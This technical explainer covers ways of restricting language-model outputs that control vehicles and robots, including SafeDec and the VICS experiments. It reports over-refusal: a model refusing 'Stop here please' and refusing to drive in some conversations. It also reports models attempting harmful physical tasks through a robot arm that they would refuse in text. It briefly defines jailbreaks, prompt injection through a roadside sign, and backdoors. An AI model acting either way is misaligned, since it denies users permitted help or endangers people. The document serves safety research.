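# Restricting the Outputs of Language Models That Control Vehicles and Robots

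## How a language model's output becomes movement, and where it can be restricted

A language model is a computer program that generates text one small piece at a time, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. Engineers now connect such models to robots, drones and cars, where the output causes movement. Some of these machines take steering and speed commands directly from the model, while others accept only named manoeuvres, which conventional software carries out. In either case, designers can block some of the model's output before it reaches the motors.

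*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides driving systems into two families. In an end-to-end system, one model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "overtake the lorry", and outputs an action. In a dual-system design, a slower language model passes guidance to a separate planner, which works out the trajectory.

### One request in two designs

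Suppose a car runs a vision-language-action model, which takes images and instructions and outputs robot actions directly. Software splits the passenger's words into tokens, the units of text or action that a model generates one at a time, and adds the camera images to the same sequence. The model then generates more tokens, which represent motion. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes such a model, LinkVLA, whose designers merged a codebook of driving actions with the ordinary text vocabulary, so that a single list contains both words and movements.

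The model might first output a token for two degrees of left steering and a token for 90 km/h, then generate the next pair a fraction of a second later. These are low-level commands, or instructions for immediate motion. Overtaking is awkward to forbid by name because it consists of many such commands and no single token represents it.

Real systems often combine more than one method. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) presents a model that has 2,048 movement tokens and uses ten at a time to describe the next 2.5 seconds, but the tokens determine only the target speed. A small additional network computes the steering path as 20 points, and a PID controller (a standard feedback loop that continually corrects deviations from the path) steers the car along them. Restricting the tokens would therefore affect the car's speed but not its steering.

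*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) illustrates the last stage, from command to actuator, on a real car. General-purpose models drove a Toyota Corolla round a cone course in a parking lot by calling a function, set_motion, with a direction, a percentage of the maximum steering angle, a speed between 0.5 and 3.5 metres per second and a duration. A controller turned the percentage into a steering-wheel angle. The driving software openpilot converted that angle into a target curvature and then into a steering torque within fixed bounds, while a separate loop held the speed. Although set_motion is a function call, its arguments are low-level, because the model still determines how far the wheel turns.

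A different model, given the same request, can only output calls such as change_lane(left). This is a high-level action interface, a fixed set of named actions that other software turns into motion. The model supplies no angles, and a controller calculates the steering curve. Qu, Chen and Labi (2026), in *Jev with Foresight*, built a simulated driver of this type, Jev-AD, with five actions: LEFT, RIGHT, IDLE, FASTER and SLOWER. It selects one every half-second, so it overtakes by selecting LEFT, then FASTER, then IDLE several times, then RIGHT. In Talk2Drive, a similar open-source voice-control system, a speech-recognition program transcribes the driver's words, a language model selects a script, and the script controls the vehicle.

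Language models can be too slow to control a vehicle's motion directly, which is one reason to leave it to a controller. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in Talk2Drive. Three of them took between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds on average to turn speech into a command, and the fourth once took 105 seconds. In DrivingBench, the Corolla typically moved about four metres between the last image that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received and the moment the car accepted the model's next command. On a motorway, a lane-keeping controller can keep steering during such a delay, which a model that has to supply each steering angle itself cannot do.

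### Tokens, logits and masking

At every step the model computes a score, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Software then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

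Token masking sets a token's probability to zero before the model selects its next token. In practice, the software sets the token's logit to minus infinity, as *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) does for navigation robots. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the token drops out of the sum of exponentials used to calculate the probabilities. For example, a hypothetical robot has four movement tokens with logits of 2.48 for "forward" and 1.39, 1.10 and 0 for the others. Their exponentials are about 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Masking "forward" reduces the sum to 8.

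| Token | Exponential of the logit | Probability before | Probability after masking "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward | 12 | 0.60 | 0 |
| left | 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| right | 3 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| back | 1 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The robot now cannot select "forward" at this step, but the other options are no better than before. The probability of "left" rose to 0.50 only because the mask removed "forward", and if there is a wall on the left, the mask has made a collision with it more likely.

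Constrained decoding means masking or reweighting tokens during generation so that the output meets a stated rule. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*. Before each step, a component appends each candidate token to the text so far and returns 1 or 0 to show whether the result meets the rule. They applied this to code that calls web services, and the number of calls with illegal addresses, methods or arguments fell to zero, although a call that passes such a test can still be the wrong one for the task.

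Rules about motion, unlike rules about web addresses, can't be checked from the text alone. The command "forward" is well-formed wherever the robot stands, but whether it is dangerous depends on what lies ahead. A mask on movement tokens therefore needs an estimate of the machine's position and a dynamics model, which is a set of equations that predict the next state from the current state and a command. The mask's guarantee depends on the accuracy of both.

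Masking also needs a list of options to remove items from, and many models no longer have one for motion. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) contrasts the robot models RT-2 and OpenVLA, which output actions as tokens, with π0, which generates continuous values. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo also generates continuous values. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the model's language part writes out reasoning in tokens, and a separate network then refines random noise, over several steps, into values for acceleration and curvature. A mask could change the reasoning but not rule out a particular curve. Speed gives designers a reason to use continuous values. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that generating a trajectory as 127 tokens took 222 milliseconds, against 8.75 milliseconds for the continuous method.

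Continuous outputs can still have bounds. The model in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) passes its throttle value through a function that only returns numbers from 0 to 1, and its steering value through one that only returns numbers from −1 to 1. These bounds exclude impossible values, but they still allow the model to steer fully left at motorway speed.

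### Four places for a restriction

Between the passenger's request and the movement of the wheels there are four points at which designers can intervene.

| Place | What it can inspect | Access it needs | With the lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token | The text or actions generated so far and each candidate; physical state only if designers add it | The model's logits during generation | Mask "forward" when the lorry is too close |
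| The permitted command set | The name and arguments of a command | The software that receives the output | Accept change_lane(left), reject any call not on the list |
| The check on a plan or action | A whole plan or proposed action, with any map or sensor data that designers supply | A point at which to hold the output, and a way to judge its consequences | Reject the lane change because a car is approaching on the left |
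| The controller or interlock | Measured speed, wheel angle, gear and the like | The machine's own control software or hardware | Cap the steering torque |

Access to the model often determines where its output can be restricted. Feakins and colleagues point out that a car maker that buys a closed model has minimal access to its internals. Without access to the logits, the car maker can't mask them, but it can still check the model's output against a list of permitted commands, which requires no cooperation from the model's developer.

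Such a list excludes invented or unwanted commands, but a permitted command can be dangerous at the wrong moment. Qu and colleagues give an example from replayed traffic on a California freeway. The passenger asks to move left while a car is approaching in that lane at 18 metres per second. A version of their system without predictions selects LEFT, which is a valid action, and collides 0.95 seconds later. For each available action, the full system predicts how nearby vehicles will move over the next two seconds, and ordinary code checks whether the car would hit one. In simulated motorway merging, this cut the collision rate from 26.0% to 2.4%. Assuming instead that the other vehicles hold their speed and heading cut it to 2.8%, so most of the benefit came from checking for collisions at all rather than from the more sophisticated forecast.

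Jev-AD gives its decision model the predicted consequences and instructs it to avoid dangerous options, but does not enforce this. The model complied in 98.7% of the merging decisions in which a safe option existed. A safety filter, which blocks or changes a proposed action before the machine carries it out, would have prevented the dangerous choices in the other 1.3% wherever the predictions were correct.

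Limits in the controller restrict the machine most firmly but use the least information about what it is doing. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, let GPT-6 Astra operate a small robot arm through software whose safety functions only trimmed movements that were too fast or out of bounds. The instructions included "put the knife in the toy basket". The model attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. It failed in the other 11 because it lacked dexterity, and a speed limit applies in the same way whether the arm is holding a knife or a banana.

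An interlock is a rule in the machine that blocks a command in certain states, whoever issued it. For example, many cars will not engage reverse at speed. A similar rule for lights is relevant to the February 2026 crash in which a Lynk & Co voice assistant turned off a car's headlights. Interlocks suit commands whose danger depends on a few measurable facts. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unlocking the doors, which may be acceptable in a parked car but is not at motorway speed.

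### Rules about order and time

Masks and filters need their rules in a form that a computer can evaluate. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about order and time. It combines statements that are true or false at a given moment with operators such as G ("at all times from now on") and U ("until"). Two rules for the overtaking car could be:

- Never drive on the hard shoulder: G ¬shoulder
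- Once in the left lane, do not return to the right lane before passing the lorry: (¬right U passed) ∨ G ¬right

The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The part after "or" in the lane rule covers a car that never passes the lorry, perhaps because the lorry takes an exit. Without it, that car would break the rule even if it stayed on the left, because "until" requires the awaited event to happen. Kapoor and colleagues use the same pattern for a robot that must keep out of one region until it has reached another.

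They write their rules in signal temporal logic, a variant whose basic statements compare measured quantities with numbers. An example is "the distance to the lorry minus 2 metres is greater than zero". Such a statement shows both whether the rule holds and by how much. At 2.5 metres the rule holds by 0.5 metres, and at 1.8 metres it fails by 0.2 metres.

Both rules for the car forbid something, so software can detect a breach the moment it happens. No finite stretch of driving can break the rule "overtake the lorry at some point", because the car could still overtake later. Kapoor and colleagues consider only rules that forbid something. A shield is a safety filter that is computed from a formal rule and replaces actions that would break it. A shield for this kind of rule can therefore keep the car off the hard shoulder, but it does not ensure that the car overtakes the lorry.

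### Refusals that a model learned in training

Developers also train language models to decline harmful requests. Such a refusal is part of the model's output, and its probability varies with the wording, the images and the task. An external restriction is a separate program or device that applies to whatever the model generates.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models refused unsafe tasks much less often when they controlled a robot than when they wrote instructions. Seven current models were given five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and only the means of carrying them out varied. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, but between 18% and 25% when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the interface. Six models that directed the gripper of a physical robot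 refused 18% of 612 trials. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused none of its trials on the robot, although it had refused every request in text.

Poor object recognition explains some of the drop in refusals when models control a robot. In the transcripts from the physical robot, the most common pattern was that the model misidentified the object and never recognised the hazard. That cannot be the whole explanation, because even with a written list of the objects, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 text samples but in none of the trials where they controlled the robot arm. Each task had only one wording, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the percentages.

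*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) notes that the vision-language-action models it covers cannot refuse, because they output only actions. When a model can refuse, refusing is not always the safe outcome. In Feakins and colleagues' trials, a driver said "Stop here please", and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. During development, Ramabadran and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra refused to drive in some conversations but not in others.

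Asking the model separately whether it would carry out an instruction helps a good deal. When Grover did this, showing the model the starting camera images, it declined all 15 harmful instructions that it had attempted when controlling the arm, and none of 15 harmless ones. Grover ran the check on recorded images, not in a live control loop. The verdict also still comes from the model's training, even if ordinary code would stop the arm. Afroze and colleagues used language models only to judge spoken car commands, and the three best still approved two or three of the 161 commands that called for some other response. They conclude that an independent layer must verify permissions and vehicle state before any function runs, which seems right for any command that could cause a crash.

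### Three causes of failure

A language model that controls a machine can cause harm by mistake, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. In eight of the eleven DrivingBench attempts, the model misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. *Language2Drive* (2026) tests for another kind of error by keeping the driving scene the same and changing the instruction, and finds that a model can drive competently without reliably doing what the passenger asked.

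An attacker can also cause harm through the model's input or its training. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce output that its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model follows an instruction hidden in material it should treat only as information, such as the text on a roadside sign. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker may not need any of these methods, since Sun and colleagues obtained their results with little or no adversarial prompting.

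The remaining cause is a wrong rule, which the restriction enforces as written even though it does not match what safety requires. A well-placed restriction blocks a forbidden command whether a mistake or an attack produced it, but it cannot correct an error in its own rule. The rule may be too loose, as with the robot arm whose limits covered speed and reach but not knives. It may also be too strict or rely on outdated information. An early version of the DrivingBench software compared each proposed path with the car's current steering. In one test, the car rolled 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the software then rejected a valid turn.

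## Blocking unsafe motion commands during generation: SafeDec

Whether a motion command is safe depends on where the robot is, so a list of forbidden tokens can't make motion safe the way it can keep an insult out of a language model's text. The token "move forward" can be safe in the middle of a room but dangerous at the top of a staircase. If designers banned it everywhere, the robot could only turn and reverse. Banning longer patterns would not help, because five forward steps can take the robot across a hallway or into a stairwell, depending on where it started.

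Software could not reliably work out the robot's position from past commands, because wheels slip and furniture gets in the way. To enforce some rules, it also needs data on what the robot is holding. *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models*, an explainer on the website of SafeDec's first author, gives the example of a robot that must not enter the bedroom while carrying food.

SafeDec, which Kapoor and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses position information while the model is choosing an action. It does not change the model, so an operator can give the same robot a new rule without retraining.

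### From candidate action to new probability

At each step, a navigation model computes a logit for every action that the robot could take next. SafeDec then does three things:

1. A dynamics model predicts where each action would take the robot.
2. Software tests each predicted state against a rule in signal temporal logic.
3. Software changes the logits according to the result, recalculates the probabilities and draws an action.

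The predicted state is x̂ᵢ = f(x, aᵢ), where x is the robot's current state, aᵢ is a candidate action and f is the dynamics model. Kapoor and colleagues use a unicycle model as f, which treats the robot as a point with a heading. A forward step of length d at heading θ moves the point by d·cos θ along one axis of the floor and d·sin θ along the other, while a turn changes only θ. The model leaves out the robot's weight, its width and the furniture. It is simple, so it is easy to apply to many kinds of robot. Testing the rule adds only about 0.00001 seconds per step.

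SafeDec has two versions, which differ in how they change the logits. Hard masking removes every action whose predicted state breaks the rule φ:

zᵢ′ = −∞ if x̂ᵢ breaks φ, and zᵢ′ = zᵢ otherwise.

Soft reweighting uses the robustness score, which is the margin by which a state satisfies the rule, or a negative number if the state breaks it. If rᵢ is the score of the predicted state x̂ᵢ, the new logit is

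zᵢ′ = zᵢ + β·exp(α·rᵢ).

The number α sets how steeply the bonus grows with the score, and β sets how much weight the bonus has relative to the model's own preference. The exponential is always positive, so every action gets a bonus, safer actions get larger ones, and no action's probability falls to zero. Kapoor and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the dynamics model may be slightly wrong. An action that looks barely unsafe may be safe, and soft reweighting keeps it available. The same error can also make an unsafe action look safe, and neither version protects against that.

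The robustness score requires rules about measured quantities. SELP, an earlier system that applies temporal logic to a language model's high-level plans, uses statements that are either true or false, so it can mask a step but cannot rank two permitted steps by their safety margin.

### One decision beside a forbidden square

The hypothetical four-token robot from the earlier masking example can illustrate both versions. It now faces a forbidden square, one metre on each side, whose edge is 10 centimetres ahead. A forward or backward step moves the robot 20 centimetres, and a turn rotates it on the spot.

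When the robot is directly in front of the square or inside it, the robustness score is the robot's distance in metres to the nearest edge, with a minus sign if the robot is inside. "Forward" would put the robot 10 centimetres inside the square, so its score is −0.1. A turn leaves the robot where it is, with a score of 0.1, and "back" raises the score to 0.3. The table gives the resulting probabilities for α = 1.

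| Action | Robustness score | Model alone | Hard masking | Soft, β = 5 | Soft, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | −0.1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| left | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| right | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| back | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

With β = 5, the software adds 5·exp(−0.1), or about 4.52, to the logit of "forward" and 5·exp(0.3), or about 6.75, to the logit of "back". This halves the probability of "forward", but it is still the most likely action, so software that always took the top token would drive into the square. With β = 10, the chance of driving into the square falls to 8%, but the robot backs away more than half the time, even if the object it is looking for is on the left.

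The exponential also makes the software strongly favour some actions over others when the robot is far from danger. Suppose the robot is three metres from the square and a forward step would bring it to 2.8 metres. With α = 1 and β = 5, the bonus would make "forward" about 80 million times less likely relative to a turn, although nothing is at risk. A much smaller α would reduce this effect, as would reweighting only when there is danger. The conference poster by Kapoor and colleagues describes the procedure in the latter way: the software reweights and draws again if it predicts a violation.

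A simple filter instead lets the model choose an action first, then replaces it with a fixed action if the predicted state breaks the rule. Kapoor and colleagues used a turn on the spot as the fixed action in their comparison. If the hypothetical robot's filter always substituted a right turn, the probability of turning right would rise from 0.15 to 0.75, although the model prefers left. Hard masking keeps the 4-to-3 preference for left over right, which might help the robot reach its goal.

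### Hard masking and the model's preferences

*Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025), the first version of the SafeDec paper, includes a short proof that hard masking enforces the rule. The first action satisfies the rule because the mask removes every action that would break it. If all actions up to a given step satisfy the rule, the mask allows only next actions that continue to satisfy it, so the rule holds for the whole route. The proof assumes that f predicts each new state exactly and that the mask permits at least one action at every step.

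Kapoor's team had a second aim, which was to stay faithful to the model's own preferences. Ideally, the robot would choose among the routes that obey the rule in the same proportions as the original model. If π(a) is the model's probability for a whole sequence of actions a, the ideal probability is

Q(a) = π(a) / (sum of π over all sequences that obey φ)

for a sequence that obeys φ, and zero for any other. Hard masking obeys the rule but does not generally produce these proportions, because it looks only at whether the next state is allowed. *Attention Meets Reachability* makes the point for masks that enforce grammar, and it applies to movement too. As *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains, the correct proportions require weighting each next token by the model's probability of eventually completing a valid sequence.

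Suppose a model is equally likely to send a robot through either of two doors. Without restrictions, it would go on to break the rule 90% of the time after the left door and 10% of the time after the right door, so 90% of its rule-abiding routes go through the right door. Hard masking still sends the robot through each door half the time, because going through either door doesn't itself break the rule. If the robot goes through the left door, the mask will probably have to block a command later.

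### Tests in simulated homes

Kapoor and colleagues tested SafeDec on three navigation policies, which are models trained to choose a robot's movements from camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug". SPOC learned by imitating shortest routes, PoliFormer combined imitation with reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and Flare is a fine-tuned version of a model that had already been trained at large scale. The robots moved through randomly generated homes in AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor scenes. Each reported figure is an average over 200 episodes, or attempts at a task, so one episode corresponds to half a percentage point.

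The ICML paper covers four rules, including staying out of forbidden zones, staying inside permitted zones and visiting places in a required order. For the forbidden-zone rule, the software placed one-metre squares at random. For the geofence, which confines a robot to permitted areas, it picked a random subset of the rooms in each home. In a video of the geofence on the *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models* (2025) project page, the mask keeps the robot out of a room. The robot then takes another route, explores other rooms and finds the apple it was looking for.

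For each of these two rules, the table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot followed the rule, and then the percentage in which it completed its task.

| Rule and method | SPOC | Flare | PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zones: no constraint | 72.0 / 82.5 | 75.5 / 82.0 | 77.0 / 82.5 |
| Forbidden zones: simple filter | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 75.5 |
| Forbidden zones: hard masking | 100 / 72.5 | 100 / 81.0 | 100 / 78.5 |
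| Forbidden zones: soft reweighting | 93.0 / 76.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |
| Geofence: no constraint | 78.0 / 81.5 | 68.0 / 81.0 | 73.0 / 81.5 |
| Geofence: simple filter | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 66.5 | 100 / 67.5 |
| Geofence: hard masking | 100 / 76.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 100 / 72.5 |
| Geofence: soft reweighting | 95.5 / 80.0 | 80.0 / 71.5 | 85.5 / 77.5 |

Without a constraint, the robots followed the rule in 68% to 78% of episodes and completed 81% to 82.5% of tasks. With either the filter or hard masking, they followed the rule in 100% of episodes. They completed 66.5% to 78.5% of tasks with the filter and 67.5% to 81% with hard masking. With soft reweighting, they followed the rule in 80% to 95.5% of episodes and completed 71.5% to 83.5% of tasks.

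Some of the ranges in Kapoor and colleagues' summaries are narrower than these figures. The poster reports that hard masking beats filtering by 0.5 to 3 points of task success, which fits the forbidden-zone rule, but the advantage reaches 5 points under the geofence. An earlier draft reports that hard masking lowers task success by 5 to 10 points, but the drop in the table ranges from 1 point, for Flare with forbidden zones, to 13.5 points, for Flare with the geofence.

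Hard masking did better than the filter in all six comparisons, so it probably has a real but modest advantage. The smallest gap, for SPOC with forbidden zones, is one episode out of 200. All of the rule satisfaction came from checking the predicted state, which the filter also does. Hard masking also chooses better replacements for blocked commands, but a company that can't access a model's logits could get most of the benefit from a filter.

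The task-success figures count an episode as a success even if the robot crossed a forbidden zone, which favours the unconstrained robots. The table allows a fairer comparison, of episodes in which the robot both completed the task and kept the rule. Unconstrained SPOC kept the forbidden-zone rule in 72% of episodes, so it did both in at most 72%, compared with 72.5% for SPOC with hard masking. For Flare the figures are at most 75.5% without a constraint and 81% with hard masking, and for PoliFormer at most 77% and 78.5%. Hard masking therefore did not reduce the number of tasks that the robots completed while keeping the forbidden-zone rule. The geofence results don't show whether the same is true for that rule, because the possible range for the unconstrained robots includes the result for hard masking.

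Kapoor's team considers soft reweighting the better balance between safety and task success. Compared with hard masking, it raised task success by 1.5 to 5 points and lowered rule satisfaction by 4.5 to 20 points. That tradeoff is reasonable if the rule is a preference, such as keeping off a clean carpet, but not if the rule keeps a robot away from a staircase. The balance also depends on β and on the policy. Kapoor and colleagues found that raising β to 10 improved both measures for PoliFormer, while higher values improved rule satisfaction but reduced task success. For Flare, larger values of β improved rule satisfaction but reduced task success, so an engineer would have to tune β for each model.

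### Comparison with safety training

Developers can also try to make the policy itself safer. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues provoke a wide range of unsafe behaviour and then train the policy with safe reinforcement learning, which penalises or limits unsafe behaviour as well as rewarding the policy for completing a task. After training, the policy chooses its actions without a separate rule checker.

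According to *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models*, a drawback of this approach is that the safety requirement has to be part of the training data and the penalties. If a family decides after training that the robot must stay out of the nursery, SafeVLA would need more training, whereas SafeDec would need the nursery's coordinates. There is also no proof that a trained policy will follow the rule on every run.

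A policy trained to avoid knocking things over can react to a vase that it sees for the first time, whereas SafeDec needs someone to enter the vase's coordinates. The two approaches can therefore complement each other, and Kapoor and colleagues tested them together by adding SafeDec to two policies that had already undergone safe reinforcement learning. They report that it substantially reduced the safety cost of both, meaning the penalty that the simulator records for unsafe events. However, lowering the safety cost can make a policy worse at its task. When Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) adapted the soft version to SafeVLA policies in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, task success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points.

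### When the prediction is slightly wrong

The 100% figures hold when the robot moves as the assumed unicycle model predicts. To test what happens when it doesn't, Kapoor and colleagues added random errors to the motion, typically one centimetre per step in position (5% of a forward step) and one degree in rotation (3.3% of a turn).

| Method | SPOC | Flare | PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard masking, exact motion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
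| Hard masking, noisy motion | 96.0% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Soft reweighting, exact motion | 93.0% | 83.0% | 87.5% |
| Soft reweighting, noisy motion | 88.0% | 81.0% | 84.0% |

Kapoor's team describes this as graceful degradation, and hard masking is still far better than no constraint. But an error of about a centimetre per step raised its violations from zero to between six and nine in 200 episodes. Rule satisfaction under soft reweighting fell by 2 to 5 points, so keeping every action available did not clearly make it less sensitive to noise.

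Adding a safety margin of a few centimetres around each forbidden square would probably prevent many of these violations, because a robot that overshoots slightly would enter only the margin. The necessary width depends on how often the robot measures its position. If it takes an accurate measurement before every decision, the margin has to cover the error of one step. If it estimates its position from past commands, errors accumulate along the route and a fixed margin will eventually be too small.

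Even if its predictions were exact, the software could miss a violation because it tests only the position at the end of each step. A robot that moves 20 centimetres at a time could cut across the corner of a forbidden square between two permitted positions. The rules also represent the robot as a single point, so its body could extend into a forbidden zone while that point remains outside. A margin around each zone would address both problems.

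One published result changed between versions. In the earlier version, *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models*, SPOC stayed out of forbidden zones in 97% of episodes with either hard masking or the simple filter. In the later version, both figures are 100%. Because the two methods had the same failure rate, a shared cause is more likely than a fault in the masking. For example, some episodes may have begun with the robot already inside a forbidden square, where no action could undo the violation.

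### When no action is left

Hard masking could in principle remove every action. All the logits would then be minus infinity, and the softmax would divide zero by zero. The paper specifies no emergency stop or other default action for this case, and its proof assumes that a permitted action exists.

The gap matters less for the robots in these tests because they can turn on the spot, and under the unicycle model a turn does not change their position. A robot outside every forbidden square therefore always has an action that the forbidden-zone rule permits, and a robot inside its geofence always has one that the geofence rule permits.

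Hard masking can leave the robot with no permitted move once it is inside a forbidden area, for example because its wheels slipped or a person moved it. From the middle of a forbidden one-metre square, every 20-centimetre step and every turn leaves the robot inside the square, so hard masking rejects them all, including the steps towards the exit. Soft reweighting would still give a somewhat larger bonus to a step towards the edge. A designer who uses hard masking needs a separate rule for this situation, such as "stop and call for help" or "take the shortest way out".

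A road vehicle could reach such a state without any slip or measurement error. SafeDec's tests involved navigation policies for indoor robots that move in short steps around fixed zones, whereas a car cannot turn on the spot or stop within one step. At 25 metres per second, with firm braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 39 metres to stop. Software that checked only the next half-second could detect a violation too late to avoid it. The formulas allow predictions over several steps, each starting from the previous predicted state, but small errors then accumulate. A version for cars would also have to predict the movements of other vehicles, which do not follow from the car's own commands.

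### What SafeDec needs

SafeDec needs logits for a list of action tokens, so it does not work with closed models that return only a finished action, or with models that generate continuous values. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, by English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), proposes a separate method for guiding generation in models that use flow matching, a technique that turns random noise into a movement. They criticise existing safety measures for preventing only collisions that the robot's next action would cause. SafeDec has the same limitation when it checks a single step ahead.

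The robot must know its own position accurately. In a simulator the software can read the exact coordinates, but a real robot has to estimate them from cameras and other sensors. If the estimate is half a metre off, the mask will apply the rule half a metre from where it should. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* says its results should transfer to physical robots because SPOC has already run on them with little loss of performance. That is evidence about how well SPOC navigates, but the paper tested SafeDec only in simulation.

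Finally, someone has to write the rule in advance, in terms of quantities that the robot measures. "Stay out of this rectangle" is easy to express this way, but "don't frighten the cat" requires measuring where the cat is and deciding how close is too close. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can be difficult to design and suggest that language models might eventually write them. That would save work, but SafeDec wouldn't detect a mistake in the generated rule.

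## Safe moves that leave no safe way to finish: the VICS experiments

SafeDec checks whether a robot's next position breaks a rule, but a robot can obey the rule at every step and still get stuck. Suppose a household robot is looking for an apple and drives into a narrow gap between a sofa and a wall. It touches nothing and enters no forbidden zone, so the check permits the move. Once the robot is in the gap, the model keeps outputting "forward", and the robot pushes against the wall until time runs out.

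Nguyen and colleagues call such a move a safe dead end. It passes the local safety check but leaves the model no chance of completing the task safely. Whether a move is a dead end depends on the model as well as on the room. A model that never reverses is trapped in a gap that a different controller might back out of.

Filtering can make dead ends more likely. Nguyen's team constructed an example in which a model gives a probability of 16/27 to an unsafe shortcut, 8/27 to a safe dead end and a combined 3/27 to two actions that can succeed. Filtering out the shortcut raises the probability of the dead end from 8/27 (about 30%) to 8/11 (about 73%).

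### Feasible-future mass

Feasible-future mass measures how much of what could happen after an action ends in safe completion of the task, assuming that the same model keeps choosing the robot's actions. Futures in which the robot fails or exceeds its safety limit count as zero. The others can count for more if they earn more reward or cause less harm. For a candidate action a, the formula is

Z(a) = E[S · exp(βR − λC)].

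E is the average over possible futures after a. S is 1 if the robot completes the task within the safety limit and 0 otherwise. R and C are the reward and safety cost that follow, and β and λ set how much each matters. If β and λ are both zero, the exponential equals 1 and Z(a) is the probability of safe completion.

An ideal decoder would multiply Z(a) by π(a), the model's probability for the action, and by a factor for the action's immediate reward and cost. The table shows a hypothetical choice between two moves with the same immediate reward and cost, with β and λ set to zero.

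| Move | Safety margin after the move | Model's probability | Chance of safe completion | Product | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.5 m | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 0.5 m | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 1 |

A filter that uses only the safety margin doesn't favor either move, so the robot still goes left 70% of the time. It completes the task safely in 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, of attempts, whereas always going right would raise this to 80%. If the left move had a 0.1 chance of safe completion, its product would be 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07, and its ideal probability would be 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.24), or about 23%.

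This is the weighting that hard masking lacked in the earlier two-door example, with the added requirement that the robot finish its task. It is hard to calculate because the future also depends on objects that the cameras may not show.

One solution is to simulate many futures for each action, and Nguyen and colleagues derive how many are enough. Suppose every workable action has at least a 50% chance of safe completion and the best action's product is twice the runner-up's. Their formula then requires about 500 simulations for each of 13 actions to identify the best one with 95% confidence. If some workable actions had only a 10% chance of safe completion, it would require more than 12,000 per action. The robot would need a new set of simulations at every step.

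### How VICS-G chooses an action

VICS stands for Viability-Corrected Sampling, and VICS-G is its general-purpose version. It runs no simulations and instead uses the robot's recent history as a rough sign of whether an action still leads anywhere. The model itself does not change. At each step:

1. The model draws an action as usual.
2. A gate checks whether this action repeats one that has just failed or caused a collision, whether a rule explicitly prohibits it, and whether it would end the task with the target out of view or, in some tasks, too far away. If none of these applies, the robot executes the action.
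3. Otherwise, software gathers the 12 actions that the model considers most likely, plus the drawn action if it is not among them. It removes those that fail its safety and task checks, and normally any that the model considers over 400 times less likely than its favourite.
4. Software scores the remaining actions. The one with the highest score replaces the drawn action if it passes a final check.

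The score of an action a is log π(a) + ρ(a) + 0.1·z(a). The local term ρ falls after recent harm, repeated actions and failed retries. Unlike SafeDec's robustness score, it does not measure the distance to a forbidden zone. The term z, a stand-in for feasible-future mass, gives a small bonus for turning or moving forward and a penalty for repeating recent actions.

Suppose a robot has moved forward in three of its last five steps. The latest attempt failed, hit a chair and added to the safety cost, and no new object has come into view. Under the published formulas, "forward" then scores 5.15 points less than a turn on ρ and 0.81 points less on the weighted z. The robot will turn unless the model assigns "forward" almost 400 times the probability of a turn. Without z, the threshold would still be about 170 times, so most of the reduction in the score for "forward" comes from the penalties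 for what has just gone wrong.

The gate also tends to react after a move has failed. It does not intervene when the robot first enters the gap behind the sofa, because nothing has failed yet. VICS-G can help the robot get out after a failed move, but it seldom prevents the robot from entering a dead end.

### When no candidate survives

VICS-G executes the action the model originally drew if the checks remove every candidate or if the best replacement fails the final check. The robot may therefore repeat a move that has just caused a collision. The published procedure makes no exception for actions the gate flagged as prohibited. SafeDec's hard masking does not specify what happens when no candidates remain.

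Executing the original action makes some sense when the gate blocked it only for being a repeat, since a second push may succeed after the first fails. If the action would break a firm rule, a slow indoor robot should usually stop instead, because standing still in a hallway is inconvenient but rarely hurts anyone.

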